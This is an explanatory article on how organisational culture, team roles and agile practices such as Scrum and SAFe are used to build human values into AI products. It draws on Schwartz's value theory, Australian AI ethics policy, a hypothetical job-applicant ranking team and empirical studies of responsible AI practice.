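# Organisational culture, team roles and agile practices for building human values into AI

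## What are human values in software, and why try to secure them through process?

Human values are what people or societies consider important in life, such as fairness, privacy, freedom, security and care for nature. Organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) can try to build these values into a product by changing the algorithm, for instance by training a model until its error rates for men and women are about equal. They can also change how their people work, including who holds which role, what goes into the written requirements, what the team discusses in meetings and what managers reward. These process measures make up much of what industry calls responsible AI, which covers work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability. Research on them mostly describes what organisations do or proposes what they should do, and only a few studies measure whether anything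 changed as a result.

### Ten values in a circle

Social scientists do not agree on how many human values there are. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (Shahin, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) compares six models, which range from four broad cultural dimensions to 58 separate items. Software researchers repeatedly use the model developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. Schwartz identifies ten basic values and arranges them in a circle. The table below lists them in that order, so the values in the last and first rows are also neighbours.

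| Basic value | What a person who holds it wants | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success that others recognise | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
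| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | To keep to rules and avoid upsetting others | Conservation |
| Tradition | To honour the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The good of the people close by | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The good of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Neighbouring values in the circle share a motivation, so a person can usually pursue both at once. Values on opposite sides conflict. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere feel this conflict between openness to change and conservation, and between self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

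An AI product can bring opposite values into conflict without anyone intending it. For example, an employer who wants achievement might buy a tool that ranks job applicants by how closely they resemble the firm's best performers. Those performers rarely took years out of work, so the tool gives low scores to applicants with career gaps, many of whom stopped work to look after children or ageing parents. For them, and for anyone who cares about equal treatment, the ranking violates universalism, which lies opposite achievement on the circle.

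Surveys from 82 countries support the theory, according to Schwartz's *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012). Individuals rank the ten values very differently, but the average rankings of most societies are similar. Developers can assume that their users will recognise all ten values, but not that any particular user puts security ahead of self-direction.

The list also includes values that few people would call ethical, such as power and pleasure. A gambling app that keeps its users excited serves stimulation and hedonism, so the claim that "this software reflects human values" is weaker than it sounds. It doesn't specify whose values the developers had in mind or which ones were overridden.

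### From values to published principles

Governments and companies have tried to narrow the choice by publishing lists of principles for AI. *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), from the Australian Government, is a typical list, with eight principles. Under the principle of human, societal and environmental wellbeing, AI systems should benefit individuals, society and the environment, and organisations should account for effects beyond the organisation itself. In Schwartz's terms, this is mostly universalism. Under the principle of human-centred values, AI systems should respect human rights, diversity and individual autonomy, which corresponds to Schwartz's self-direction. This principle rules out deception and unfair manipulation. The other six principles cover fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, accountability, and contestability, meaning that people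 can challenge a decision that seriously affects them.

The principles are voluntary, unlike the European Union's AI Act, and they do not rank the values they name. Their closest guidance on conflicts between values is a remark that interference with certain human rights is permissible where it is "reasonable, necessary and proportionate". The employer with the ranking tool would still have to work out what that means for career gaps.

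Since December 2025 the government has described the eight principles in the past tense, at least as advice to business. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) replaces them. It condenses the ten "guardrails" of an earlier voluntary standard into six practices that remain in line with the principles, but it focuses much more on who does what. Organisations should name an accountable person for every AI system, consult the people it may affect, and keep a register of systems with their test results.

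The federal government still uses the principles. A policy in force since 15 December 2025 requires agencies to assess the impact of their AI projects, and the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2025) built its assessment tool around the eight principles. The APS Academy's *AI Ethics Principles*, a learning resource for all public service staff, was updated in July 2026.

Binding rules are coming, though for a narrower set of matters. In *AI in Australia's interests* (July 2026), Prime Minister Albanese and ministers Ayres and Charlton announced standards that would require large data centres to underwrite their own new power supply. They expected to legislate early in 2027. In November, Albanese added a plan to regulate frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, through a dedicated regulator, as reported in Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*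 (2026). Those companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and notify the government of incidents quickly. An engineer or an accountant can check whether a data centre has met a duty to pay for its power supply, but most of what teams work from is still closer to "AI systems should benefit the environment", which neither can check.

### Two weeks in the life of a team

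An AI system goes through the same stages as other software: idea and requirements, design, building, testing, release, monitoring and retirement. Engineers call this sequence the software development life cycle (SDLC). AI adds a good deal of work on data. People have to collect and label examples, choose what the model should predict, train it and compare its predictions with known answers. The work continues after release, because the cases the model handles may drift away from those in its training data. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* that developers also cannot fully specify such a system in advance, because it solves problems with some independence.

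Most teams practise agile development, which means building in short cycles with frequent feedback and changing plans, rather than going through these stages once, in order, from a fixed plan. Scrum, the most widely used agile method, has fixed roles, regular meetings called ceremonies, and written items called artefacts, from which the team works. Its cycles, called sprints, usually last one to four weeks.

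A hypothetical team of eight is building a tool that ranks job applications. On the first Monday of a two-week sprint, the team meets for sprint planning. The product owner, who decides what the team builds and in what order, brings the backlog, a ranked list of work. The top item is a user story, a short requirement in a standard form: "As a recruiter, I want applicants ranked by suitability, so that I can read the best ones first." The story has an acceptance criterion, a testable condition for this one piece of work, which is that the tool must rank 10,000 applications in under a minute. The team also has a Definition of Done, a list of conditions that all its work must meet. A second developer must have reviewed the code, and every automated test must pass.

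Each morning the team holds a stand-up of about fifteen minutes. The Scrum master, who looks after the method and clears obstacles, keeps it short. On Thursday a data scientist mentions that one branch of the client's business never recorded performance ratings, and proposes leaving that branch out of the training data. Nobody objects. On the second Friday, in the sprint review, the team shows the working tool to the client, who is pleased. In the retrospective, where the team members discuss how they worked, they agree to start stand-ups ten minutes later. Then they plan the next sprint.

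A large organisation has many such teams, and the Scaled Agile Framework (SAFe) is one method for coordinating them. *How Can Human Values Be Addressed in Agile Methods?* (Hussain, Shahin and colleagues, 2021), a case study of one organisation that uses SAFe, describes the framework's simplest configuration in version 4.6. Teams of seven to nine people work in sprints of equal length. Between five and twelve teams, or roughly 35 to 108 people, form an "agile release train", which plans and releases on a common schedule. The developer who notices a problem with the data may therefore be on a different team from the person who chose the data.

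Agile development has its own values, which are easy to confuse with human values in Schwartz's sense. The Agile Manifesto, the movement's founding statement, puts individuals and interactions before processes and tools, working software before comprehensive documentation, customer collaboration before contract negotiation, and responding to change before following a plan. These are preferences about how to make software. Hussain and colleagues note that agile practitioners tend to use "values" to mean principles of method, although trust and respect appear in both vocabularies. They also cite a study by Fagerholm and Pagels, who drew on the views of 61 developers and found the two sets of values related but distinct. Agile teams usually use the singular "value" to mean what the product is worth to the business.

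A team can therefore follow the Manifesto fully and still do nothing for the people its software affects. In the example above, the team collaborates with the employer, who is its customer, but the applicants never attend a sprint review. The preference for working software over documentation is also in tension with many process measures, because they tend to add documents.

### The argument for process measures

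Supporters of process measures start from the gap between principles and practice. Lu and colleagues reviewed 159 studies that offer concrete solutions for responsible AI. Organisations had by then issued nearly a hundred sets of ethical principles, which the reviewers judged too high-level to show engineers how to design for a principle or track it. Teams either left ethical requirements out or wrote them down as broad project goals. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), based on interviews with researchers and engineers at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, examines the same gap. Officials have tried to narrow it by breaking principles into tasks. For the wellbeing principle, Australia's Department of Finance advises governments to consult affected groups early and assess whether an AI project's benefits outweigh its risks. Developers must still decide how to handle specific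 problems, such as one branch's missing ratings.

Teams make many choices about values during ordinary work, usually without describing them that way. Leaving out the branch, for example, was a choice of data. If that branch employs most of the firm's older workers, the model will learn what a good employee looks like almost entirely from younger ones.

The team also chose a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what it cares about. Nobody can measure "suitability" directly, so the team used managers' performance ratings. Length of service or sales figures would each have favoured different people, and ratings carry over whatever prejudices the managers had.

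The team also has to choose which error to accept. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them could do the job well. With a strict cut-off, the recruiter reads 100 applications, 60 of them from suitable people, and the other 40 suitable people are rejected automatically. With a looser cut-off, the recruiter reads 250 applications, 85 of them from suitable people, and only 15 suitable people are rejected automatically. No calculation shows which cut-off is right, because that depends on how much a recruiter's time matters compared with an applicant's chance of a job. Somebody on the team will decide, perhaps by leaving a default setting alone. The stakes grow with scale. The fuller implementation text of the Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* warns that a biased shortlisting system could reject hundreds of qualified candidates before anyone notices.

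Technical tools help with only part of this. Lu and colleagues observe that algorithmic methods concentrate on the few principles that researchers can define mathematically, chiefly privacy and fairness. Tools also depend on people to use them. Software that compares rejection rates between groups helps only if a developer runs it, finds data on the groups, picks one of several definitions of fairness and has time to act on the result. Supporters conclude that organisations should change how teams work, so that asking about the missing branch is someone's job and the team sets aside time for it.

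This argument seems right, but its last step shows only that human choices matter. Its supporters also need to show that a given meeting or document improves those choices, which is a separate, empirical question. A checklist, too, does nothing unless somebody fills it in honestly, and a new role achieves little if nobody listens to the person who holds it.

The causes are also disputed. Hussain and colleagues blame the neglect of values partly on development methods that lack guidance, which process measures could supply. But they also list the drive for profit, the lack of diversity among the industry's leaders and the absence of legislation. A better user story or a well-run workshop should help if developers mainly lack know-how, but if they know what to do and their employer rewards something else, process measures will help only where they shift authority or rewards.

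The law firm Maddocks, summarising the 2025 Responsible AI Index, reports that 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance, while only 29% had implemented responsible AI practices. This gap fits both explanations, since respondents may not know how to act on their principles, or may know how but have no reason to.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that designers build values into things is older than the current interest in AI. In his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that technology is not neutral, because designers' choices can embed power and authority in what they make. In the 1990s, human–computer interaction researchers, including Batya Friedman, Helen Nissenbaum and Ben Shneiderman, argued that designers could also aim for ethical ideals such as privacy and user autonomy.

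Friedman's work grew into value sensitive design, which accounts for human values systematically throughout a technology's design. Its practitioners consider people who never use the product as well as its users. For the ranking tool, that would include the applicants. A review by Friedman and colleagues describes 14 of the approach's methods, such as writing scenarios that bring out the values at stake. According to Hussain and colleagues, the approach had still not become established in everyday software development by 2021.

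Software engineers came to the subject late. Shahin and colleagues report that Perera and colleagues reviewed the abstracts of 1,350 papers from four leading software engineering venues between 2015 and 2018. Only 216 (16%) were directly relevant to human values, and security and privacy received far more attention than values such as social justice. In *A case for human values in software engineering*, Whittle, Ferrario and colleagues (2021) drew on projects with not-for-profit organisations and proposed that teams record a value as the reason for each requirement. They also suggested adding a "critical friend" to agile teams, who speaks up for values when the team makes decisions.

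Shahin and colleagues found 51 proposed solutions in the literature up to 2020. Most are for the early stages of requirements and design, and 31 help teams find out what people's values are. Far fewer help with implementation and testing, where the ranking tool's team lost a branch from its data. Much of this literature also comes from one circle of Australian researchers. Jon Whittle co-wrote all four software engineering papers cited here by Lu, Hussain, Shahin, Whittle and their colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be.

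### Four levels of effect

Somebody who reports that a process measure "works" may be claiming an effect at any of four levels: what developers notice, what they decide, the system they release, or what happens to people. One such measure would be an afternoon workshop on fairness for the ranking tool's team.

Developers' attention has changed if they start mentioning carers with career gaps when asked whom the tool might harm. The team's decisions have changed if it stops using career gaps as an input to the model. The released system has changed if tests show that the new version shortlists carers as often as equally qualified applicants without gaps. People are affected if more carers get interviews and jobs.

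Each of these can happen without the next. Developers may notice the problem and raise it, but the product owner may postpone it because the client wants the tool by Friday. The team may remove career gaps from the inputs without changing the results, because the model can infer the gaps from the dates of each applicant's previous jobs. The tool may treat carers equally while recruiters continue to reject them at interview. A later level can also improve without any change at an earlier one. If the team's supplier replaces the underlying model with a better one, the tool may become fairer even though nobody on the team considered fairness. A good system is therefore weak evidence that the workshop had any effect.

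Losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose the workshop leads developers to notice 80 problems they would otherwise have missed. If half of those change a decision, half of those decisions change how the system behaves, and half of those changes affect applicants, then noticing the problem makes a difference to applicants in only 10 of the 80 cases. The fractions are invented, and in a real organisation any of them could be close to zero.

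The evidence also gets harder to collect at each level. A questionnaire at the end of the workshop can show a change in what developers say they notice. A researcher needs the team's records or access to its meetings to detect a change in decisions, and needs the versions from before and after to detect a change in the system. Finding out whether more carers got jobs would take months of hiring data from the employer and a comparison group of similar employers whose tool had not changed.

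## What do development teams do about values now?

Most of what researchers know about how development teams handle values comes from asking the teams. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. Researchers held interviews in 106 of these studies, speaking to 27 people on average. They ran surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks about what they are doing, and only two included controlled experiments. Readers can learn a good deal from these studies about what practitioners notice, or say they notice, but much less about what they decide, and even less about the systems they release.

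The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, ran keyword searches in four computer science databases, looked through databases for other fields such as medicine, and then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed studies from 2018 to August 2025 in which industry practitioners took part. This rule excludes papers that test a tool or an algorithm without involving practitioners, so the review is not a good source of evidence on whether fairness tools make systems fairer.

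The participants come mostly from a few Western countries. By the reviewers' count, 130 of the 161 papers include people from the United States, 62 include people from the United Kingdom or the rest of Europe, and only 9 include people from Asia. Elsewhere the review puts the American share at 38%, which is inconsistent with 130 papers, but the sample is clearly skewed on either figure. Most of the studies also concern predictive models, such as those that rank job applicants, and teams that now build on generative AI may work differently.

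Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they are assessing their employer's industry. All nine have published studies that meet the review's criteria, so they are also partly assessing their own past work. This is a reason to be more sceptical of the review's favourable findings than of its unfavourable ones.

### More awareness, but still not a priority

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work until a researcher raised the subject. Some thought their work posed no such problems. If anyone tested a model for fairness, it was usually because one developer cared about it or a public incident had forced the company to react. Developers in one study had come across biases "by happenstance".

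Later accounts, from about 2023, describe companies creating posts such as responsible AI engineer and AI ethics specialist. Some teams have their own procedures for fairness testing, and look for bias in the training data while they are still defining the problem. Most practitioners used to be unfamiliar with fairness toolkits, which are software packages for comparing a model's results between groups, but many now use and adapt them. Documentation has become more regular, and it counts towards some employees' performance targets.

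Part of this growth may reflect whom researchers now talk to. Smith and colleagues' 2025 study describes dedicated pipelines for fairness testing, but they spoke to practitioners who specialise in fairness and so would be expected to test for it. Emmanuelle Vaast's study is better evidence of change, because Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue. But this is still a change in attention, and the practitioners were reporting on themselves.

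Developers who pay attention to values but lack the skill to act on them can also make poor decisions. Deng and colleagues describe developers who tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex from their data, which can fail for the same reason as deleting career gaps. Others ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify calling the model fair. More than 120 of the papers report that even people responsible for this work often lack the expertise to do it well.

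A smaller, older survey found a similar mismatch in how teams write requirements. *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 29 professionals. Most agreed that requirements should cover matters such as users' needs and explanations, but most recorded their requirements in Microsoft Office or UML, a standard notation for software diagrams. The researchers consider both poorly suited to AI.

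The most common finding in the review is that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. It appears in more than 120 of the 161 papers (about three-quarters), including the earliest studies and those from 2025. Responsible AI teams are short of staff and have to fit their evaluations into schedules and budgets that product teams set. Practitioners in two recent studies said they had time only for superficial bias checks.

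The figure of 120 counts papers in which the theme comes up. It doesn't measure what share of companies neglect the work, or how badly. Complaints of this kind are also easy to collect, since people in any specialism rarely tell an interviewer that they have enough staff. Still, so many papers by so many research groups over six years would be hard to dismiss.

A company can expand its work on values and still give it low priority. Suppose a company had no fairness specialists in 2020 and now has five. It has made progress, but if 2,000 other engineers are building and releasing models, the five can examine only a fraction of those models and will probably spend much of their time asking for more resources.

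### Forty-five hours of planning meetings

Interviewees can only report what they remember and choose to tell. Hussain and colleagues also sat in on meetings for their 2021 case study of SAFe, a framework for coordinating many agile teams. They spent a year working with a large public organisation's IT unit, whose roughly 500 people built software and provided IT services for the rest of the organisation. The unit had been introducing SAFe for three years.

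The researchers interviewed 16 people and observed stand-ups and planning meetings. They spent most of their time, about 45 hours, at four large planning events, which take place every three months. At each two-day event, 25 teams of about ten people agreed on what to build next and in what order.

People at these events talked mainly about the software's functions, dependencies between teams, delivery goals and deadlines. They rarely named values. Occasionally a related idea, such as accessibility or reliability, appeared on a storyboard and the teams discussed it. In an interview, one of the engineers who coordinate the teams called SAFe "soulless" because "it ignores the human component".

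The researchers chose the unit because it had written its organisational values into a "Cultural Handbook" and was interested in bringing them into software development. But a planning event is for sorting out dependencies and dates, so it may be the wrong meeting for judging how the unit treats values. The unit also practised human-centred design, and its designers may have discussed users' values in sessions that the researchers did not attend. The study is about software in general rather than AI, and it predates most of the growth that Deng and colleagues describe.

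The researchers used the interviews to identify five places where an organisation could bring values into SAFe: artefacts, roles, ceremonies, practices and culture. For example, a team could state a value in a user story, appoint a values champion, raise values at stand-ups, or ask test users about their values as well as usability. The organisation could also hire people who share its values.

These proposals came from practitioners, and the researchers did not test any of them. The researchers had asked the interviewees where values could come into SAFe, so the answers unsurprisingly fit SAFe. Only one of the 16 interviewees had the job title of developer, and most of the others were managers, analysts or coordinators. The people who would have to write the new user stories therefore had little say in the proposals. One business analyst argued for working through existing meetings and documents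 because a conversation about values has to start from something the teams already know.

### Privacy comes first

Four papers in the review by Deng and colleagues compare how practitioners rank values, and privacy comes first in all four. The reviewers attribute this to privacy law. Many European practitioners say they know about responsible AI, especially privacy and security, through the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In Australia, practitioners' awareness comes partly from the government's AI ethics principles, which are voluntary.

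Findings differ much more on which values come after privacy. Surveys from 2022 and 2023 found that practitioners gave fairness and transparency high priority, while surveys from 2024 and 2025 found that practitioners ranked both below reliability, safety and accountability. These four surveys are too few to establish that concern for fairness is declining, and the researchers asked different people in different settings.

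In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed 175 AI practitioners and a representative sample of 743 people in the United States. The practitioners considered responsible AI values less important than the public did, while women and Black respondents considered them more important than other groups did. A team that relies on its own sense of what matters may therefore underestimate how much people outside it care about these values.

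Practitioners and the public also rank values differently. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) reports that practitioners most often rated fairness and human autonomy as extremely important after privacy, whereas the public chose safety. The two groups appear to be the ones that Jakesch and colleagues surveyed, so the paper is probably reanalysing the same answers. The researchers also asked large language models, which ranked human autonomy last. This matters for teams that ask a chatbot to help set their priorities.

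Developers answer differently when they are the users. *AI Where It Matters* (2025) asked developers to choose five of eight principles for the AI tools they use at work. Reliability and safety came first with 85%, followed by privacy and security with 77%. Fairness and inclusiveness came last with 32% each. Random choices would have given each principle about 63%, so developers clearly gave these two low priority. One likely reason is that an unreliable coding assistant wastes the developer's time, while an unfair one mostly harms other people. By the same reasoning, a recruiter would care more about how fast a ranking tool works than about how it treats applicants with career gaps.

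### Energy use

Many practitioners care about environmental sustainability. De Martino, Lambiase and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainability of Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, interviewed eight machine learning engineers and surveyed 203 practitioners. More respondents ranked environmental sustainability first (90 of the 203) than economic or social sustainability.

Two-thirds of respondents said that their teams optimise processor use to save energy, and 36% said that they make their models smaller. About a third had used CodeCarbon, a program that estimates the energy use and emissions of running code. However, 22% had never used any sustainability tool, even though the researchers' definition included fairness toolkits.

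These figures probably make the industry look better than it is. The researchers wanted informed answers, so they screened out people who knew little about machine learning and sustainability, which removed half of the first 300 candidates. The data are also older than the publication date suggests, because 134 of the 203 respondents answered in August 2023.

The most popular measures save money as well as energy. One engineer would choose a model half the size, even if it were two percentage points less accurate, to avoid buying a bigger machine. A team that only wanted to save money would do the same. Such choices reduce energy use, but they are weak evidence that concern for the environment changed anyone's decision. Choosing a greener option that costs more would be stronger evidence, but the survey provides little information about such cases.

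Teams that do measure their energy use may not get reliable numbers. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (2025) compared estimates from CodeCarbon and similar tools with physical measurements in hundreds of experiments. The estimates generally tracked actual consumption but were off by up to 40%. They are good enough to spot a wasteful model, but a team choosing between two models that differ by 10% might pick the wrong one.

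The gap between concern and action is wider in companies that mostly use other firms' AI. For *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (2025), Sampatsing, Vos and colleagues interviewed 11 people at 10 organisations in the Netherlands in spring 2024. All 11 knew that AI harms the environment. Only one said his company monitored the harm, and six reported no action to reduce it. The other five mentioned measures such as using smaller models or not using AI where a simple dashboard would do.

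Several interviewees said "not yet". A product owner said the team had to get the product working first and would look at sustainability afterwards. By then the team will have chosen its model and supplier, probably the decisions that matter most for energy use. Others blamed the large AI companies for not disclosing how much energy their models consume. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it partly through the consulting firm Accenture, where one of them works. But they looked for people who knew about their company's sustainability efforts, so a random sample would probably show less attention to sustainability.

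More recent evidence concerns company reporting rather than teams. According to *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026), companies either leave their use of AI out of their emissions reports or include it in a general estimate based on their technology spending. A manager therefore cannot tell from these reports whether a team's choice of a smaller model affected emissions. The International Energy Agency expects the electricity consumption of AI-focused data centres to more than triple between 2025 and 2030.

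### Whom teams consult

A team can learn what other people value by asking them. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) first examined why official guidance recommends this, reading 56 documents from 29 governments, international bodies and civil society groups. Nearly all of these organisations wanted participation to give affected people more power over decisions and to help developers understand the setting where a system will operate.

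The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Most of the survey questions were about one specific system that each respondent had worked on, so that the answers would describe what people did rather than their good intentions. For each group, the table compares how many respondents thought their system affected the group with how many involved it.

| Group | Respondents who said the system affects it | Respondents who involved it |
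|---|---|---|
| People affected by the system who do not use it | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

At most one in seven of the teams building a system that affects the public involved the public, even assuming that every team that did so was building such a system. Many more respondents (58%) involved typical end users.

Kallina and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. But only about five of the 130 respondents had involved the public at all, so the test could have missed a real difference.

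The respondents' motives help explain whom they choose. They most often wanted to understand people's needs (58%) or concerns (52%) or to make the product easier to use (48%). Only 11% wanted to give a say to the people their system affects. This is the customer collaboration that the Agile Manifesto recommends, which works well for customers.

Consultation also tends to come late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which usually happen after a team has decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with its users or with others it would affect. Management or a client had set it in nearly every case. An applicant who tries out a prototype of the ranking tool can say that the form is confusing, but it is too late to object to ranking people by their resemblance to past employees. In their review,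 Deng and colleagues also found that companies have begun to involve users in testing but seldom in the original design.

Consulting people may not change the product. Nearly half of the interviewees had trouble getting their organisation to act on what they had learned. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but found that management cared only about the bad press.

The sample was mostly male and based in the United Kingdom. The researchers recruited people with an announcement about stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted practitioners who already favoured it, so involvement may well be rarer in the industry as a whole. When the researchers asked who decides whom to involve, respondents most often named the developer team (44%), followed by senior executives and the company's lawyers (35% each). Only 14% named an ethics owner, a person with specific responsibility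 for ethical questions.

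## Who on a team should answer for values?

When the data scientist building the ranking tool proposed leaving a branch out of the training data, nobody objected, and it wasn't anyone's job to object. An organisation can assign that job in three ways. It can make values part of an existing role, such as product owner or tester, it can bring in a specialist, or it can make the whole team responsible.

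Between them, the practitioners Hussain and colleagues interviewed proposed all three, and some proposed more than one. A delivery lead said that having one person "promoting for values is better than having none". She also said that leaders at every level should take this on, "not a single special role designated for values".

### Three arrangements at their best

The case for giving this responsibility to existing roles is mainly that they have power over the work. A product owner ranks the backlog, so one who cares about how the system treats applicants with career gaps can put that work near the top without persuading the rest of the team. A developer told Hussain and colleagues about a product owner at a previous employer who set four messages that the product must never depart from and measured every decision against them. Those messages concerned things like style and clarity, but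 a product owner could measure decisions against equal treatment of applicants in the same way.

In an organisation that uses SAFe, two more people have useful power. The business owner represents the product's sponsors and tells the product owner what they expect. The release train engineer coordinates the teams that release together, so they can notice when a gap in one team's data has caused a flaw in another team's model.

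Ethics specialists have time and expertise that a product owner usually lacks. Emanuel Moss, who studies such jobs, argues for them in a Marketplace interview, *Tech companies should make it someone’s job to think about ethics*. The specialist would imagine the worst uses of a product and its effects on people who never use it.

Hussain and colleagues' interviewees wanted several kinds of specialist. A values champion reminds the team about values, and a mentor coaches developers who find the subject vague. A translator puts values into terms developers can use, and an officer answers questions and checks that the team follows the rules. The organisation already had a privacy officer, who discussed with project teams what data they collected and where they stored it. This discussion was a formal part of project governance, so teams could not easily skip it. Translators may be harder to find.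 One developer called them "unicorns", saying the job needed someone who was both a strategist and a delivery person.

A simpler advantage of making the whole team responsible is that its members are there when decisions come up. The proposal to drop the branch was raised in a stand-up, which a values officer would not have attended. Another data scientist might have understood what was at stake, even if the product owner did not.

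The table applies each arrangement to the ranking tool. The interviewees' proposals mostly covered planning and testing, so the duties at release and afterwards extend their ideas.

| | Existing roles | Specialists | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea and requirements | Business owner asks whether to rank people at all; product owner adds applicants' needs to the backlog | Translator turns "equal treatment" into something developers can test | Everyone asks who could lose out |
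| Design and data | Designer plans for an applicant with a career gap as well as for a recruiter | Champion questions the use of managers' ratings | Data scientists point out missing groups |
| Building and testing | Tester compares results for carers and other applicants | Mentor helps developers choose a fairness measure | Code reviewers look for inputs that reveal career gaps |
| Release | Product owner decides whether the results are good enough | Officer advises on the release or must approve it | Anyone can ask for a delay |
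| Monitoring and retirement | Product owner reserves time for complaints and fixes | Officer reviews complaints and can recommend withdrawal | Whoever notices a problem reports it |
| Authority needed | Permission to miss a deadline | Access to information, protection and a say in release | A right to interrupt work, and someone who must reply |
| Likely failure | The deadline wins | Colleagues agree politely and change nothing | Everyone expects someone else to object |

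Product owners have a conflict of interest. Hussain and colleagues describe them as responsible for both the product's profit and its priorities. A product owner who delays the launch to fix how the tool treats carers has to explain this to a client who wanted the tool by Friday, while the carers will never know that anyone considered a delay. Adding "values" to the job description does little to resolve this conflict unless a more senior manager has agreed that the product owner may miss a deadline for such a reason.

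### Responsibility without authority

The specialists that large companies have employed for several years do very different jobs. Rismani and Moon (2022), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 job postings from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. They identified seven occupations: technical researcher, policy or social researcher, data scientist, engineer, manager, director and policy analyst. The data scientists test models for fairness and transparency, and the engineers build tools that monitor problems such as bias. Managers bring responsible AI practices into product development, while directors set company-wide strategy. Only some of these specialists would work directly with the ranking tool's developers.

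The main duties in this map include assessing impacts and interpreting policy, but not stopping a release. Postings show what employers chose to advertise, so some specialists may have had more or less power in practice. Rismani and Moon also cite Gambelin, who considers bravery the most important requirement of an AI ethicist's job. If ethicists need to be brave to do their job, their organisation has probably not given them enough authority.

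In *Ethics Owners*, Moss and Metcalf (2020) used interviews and observation to study ethics owners, the people in Silicon Valley companies who have to turn public pressure into new corporate practices. An ethics owner might, for example, turn the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guideline for rejecting problematic business customers (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, *Owning Ethics*, 2019). Product designers and engineers did not necessarily regard ethics as part of their jobs, and some colleagues saw ethics owners as a compliance function or even an annoyance.

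Ethics owners also struggle to show results. Companies like to measure success in numbers, which rarely capture the harm an ethics owner prevents. Companies also have data on their users but little on anyone else. An ethics owner for the ranking tool could find out how long recruiters spend on each application, but not what happened to the people the tool rejected. According to Harvard Business Review's *The Ethical Dilemma at the Heart of Big Tech Companies* (2019), a moral victory can look like a punishment while a questionable product earns large bonuses.

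Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) give the clearest account of the personal burden in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology and consulting companies. They call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because, without organisational support, the workers had to change their companies by persuading people.

Product teams were mostly agreeable, and one interviewee described colleagues who were happy to help, but difficulties arose when someone had to act on a recommendation. Companies organised work around product launches, so concerns that might delay a launch often went unaddressed. They rewarded measurable results, which put ethics at a disadvantage. They also reorganised their teams frequently, which Ali and colleagues associate with agile development. Each reorganisation broke up the relationships that the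 specialists relied on. This particularly weakens informal influence, since a formal right to review releases would survive a change of manager.

Individuals therefore took significant personal risks when they spoke out, which the researchers found especially damaging for workers from marginalised backgrounds. Four interviewees refused to be recorded, partly because they feared for their positions. Hussain and colleagues define a champion as someone who willingly risks position and reputation for a cause, so a company that relies on champions is asking employees to accept a risk that the company could reduce.

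These interviews cannot show how often specialists suffer for speaking out, or how many burn out. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The people who fared worst may have been the least free to talk, though people with a grievance may have been more willing to take part.

Outside reviewers also have trouble getting companies to act. Ali and colleagues cite a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that their clients or employers did not implement. One such recommendation would be enough to put an auditor in the 80%, so the figure is less damning than it sounds.

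### Who speaks up

Making everyone responsible assumes that ordinary team members will raise concerns. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 software practitioners, including developers, data scientists, testers and project managers. They recruited participants in August 2024 and January 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The survey covered software in general, and all the answers were self-reported.

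Of the 217 respondents, 123 (57%) said that their employer's software had ethical issues, most often to do with privacy when they gave details. The researchers asked these 123 people what happened next, though a few skipped some of the questions:

- 61% felt that their opinions on ethical issues had been valued.
- 25% could rarely or never intervene when they noticed an issue.
- 19% rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues.
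- 27% said that giving their views rarely or never influenced the final product.

This is more encouraging than what Ali and colleagues describe, since most respondents spoke up and thought it made a difference at least some of the time. But a developer who raises a concern and later sees the product change may credit the conversation when a customer complaint caused the change.

People who shared their views more often also tended to report more influence (rank correlation 0.585, where 1 would mean the two always rose together). Olson and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which people stop raising concerns when doing so has no effect. The correlation would look the same if people gained influence by continuing to raise concerns.

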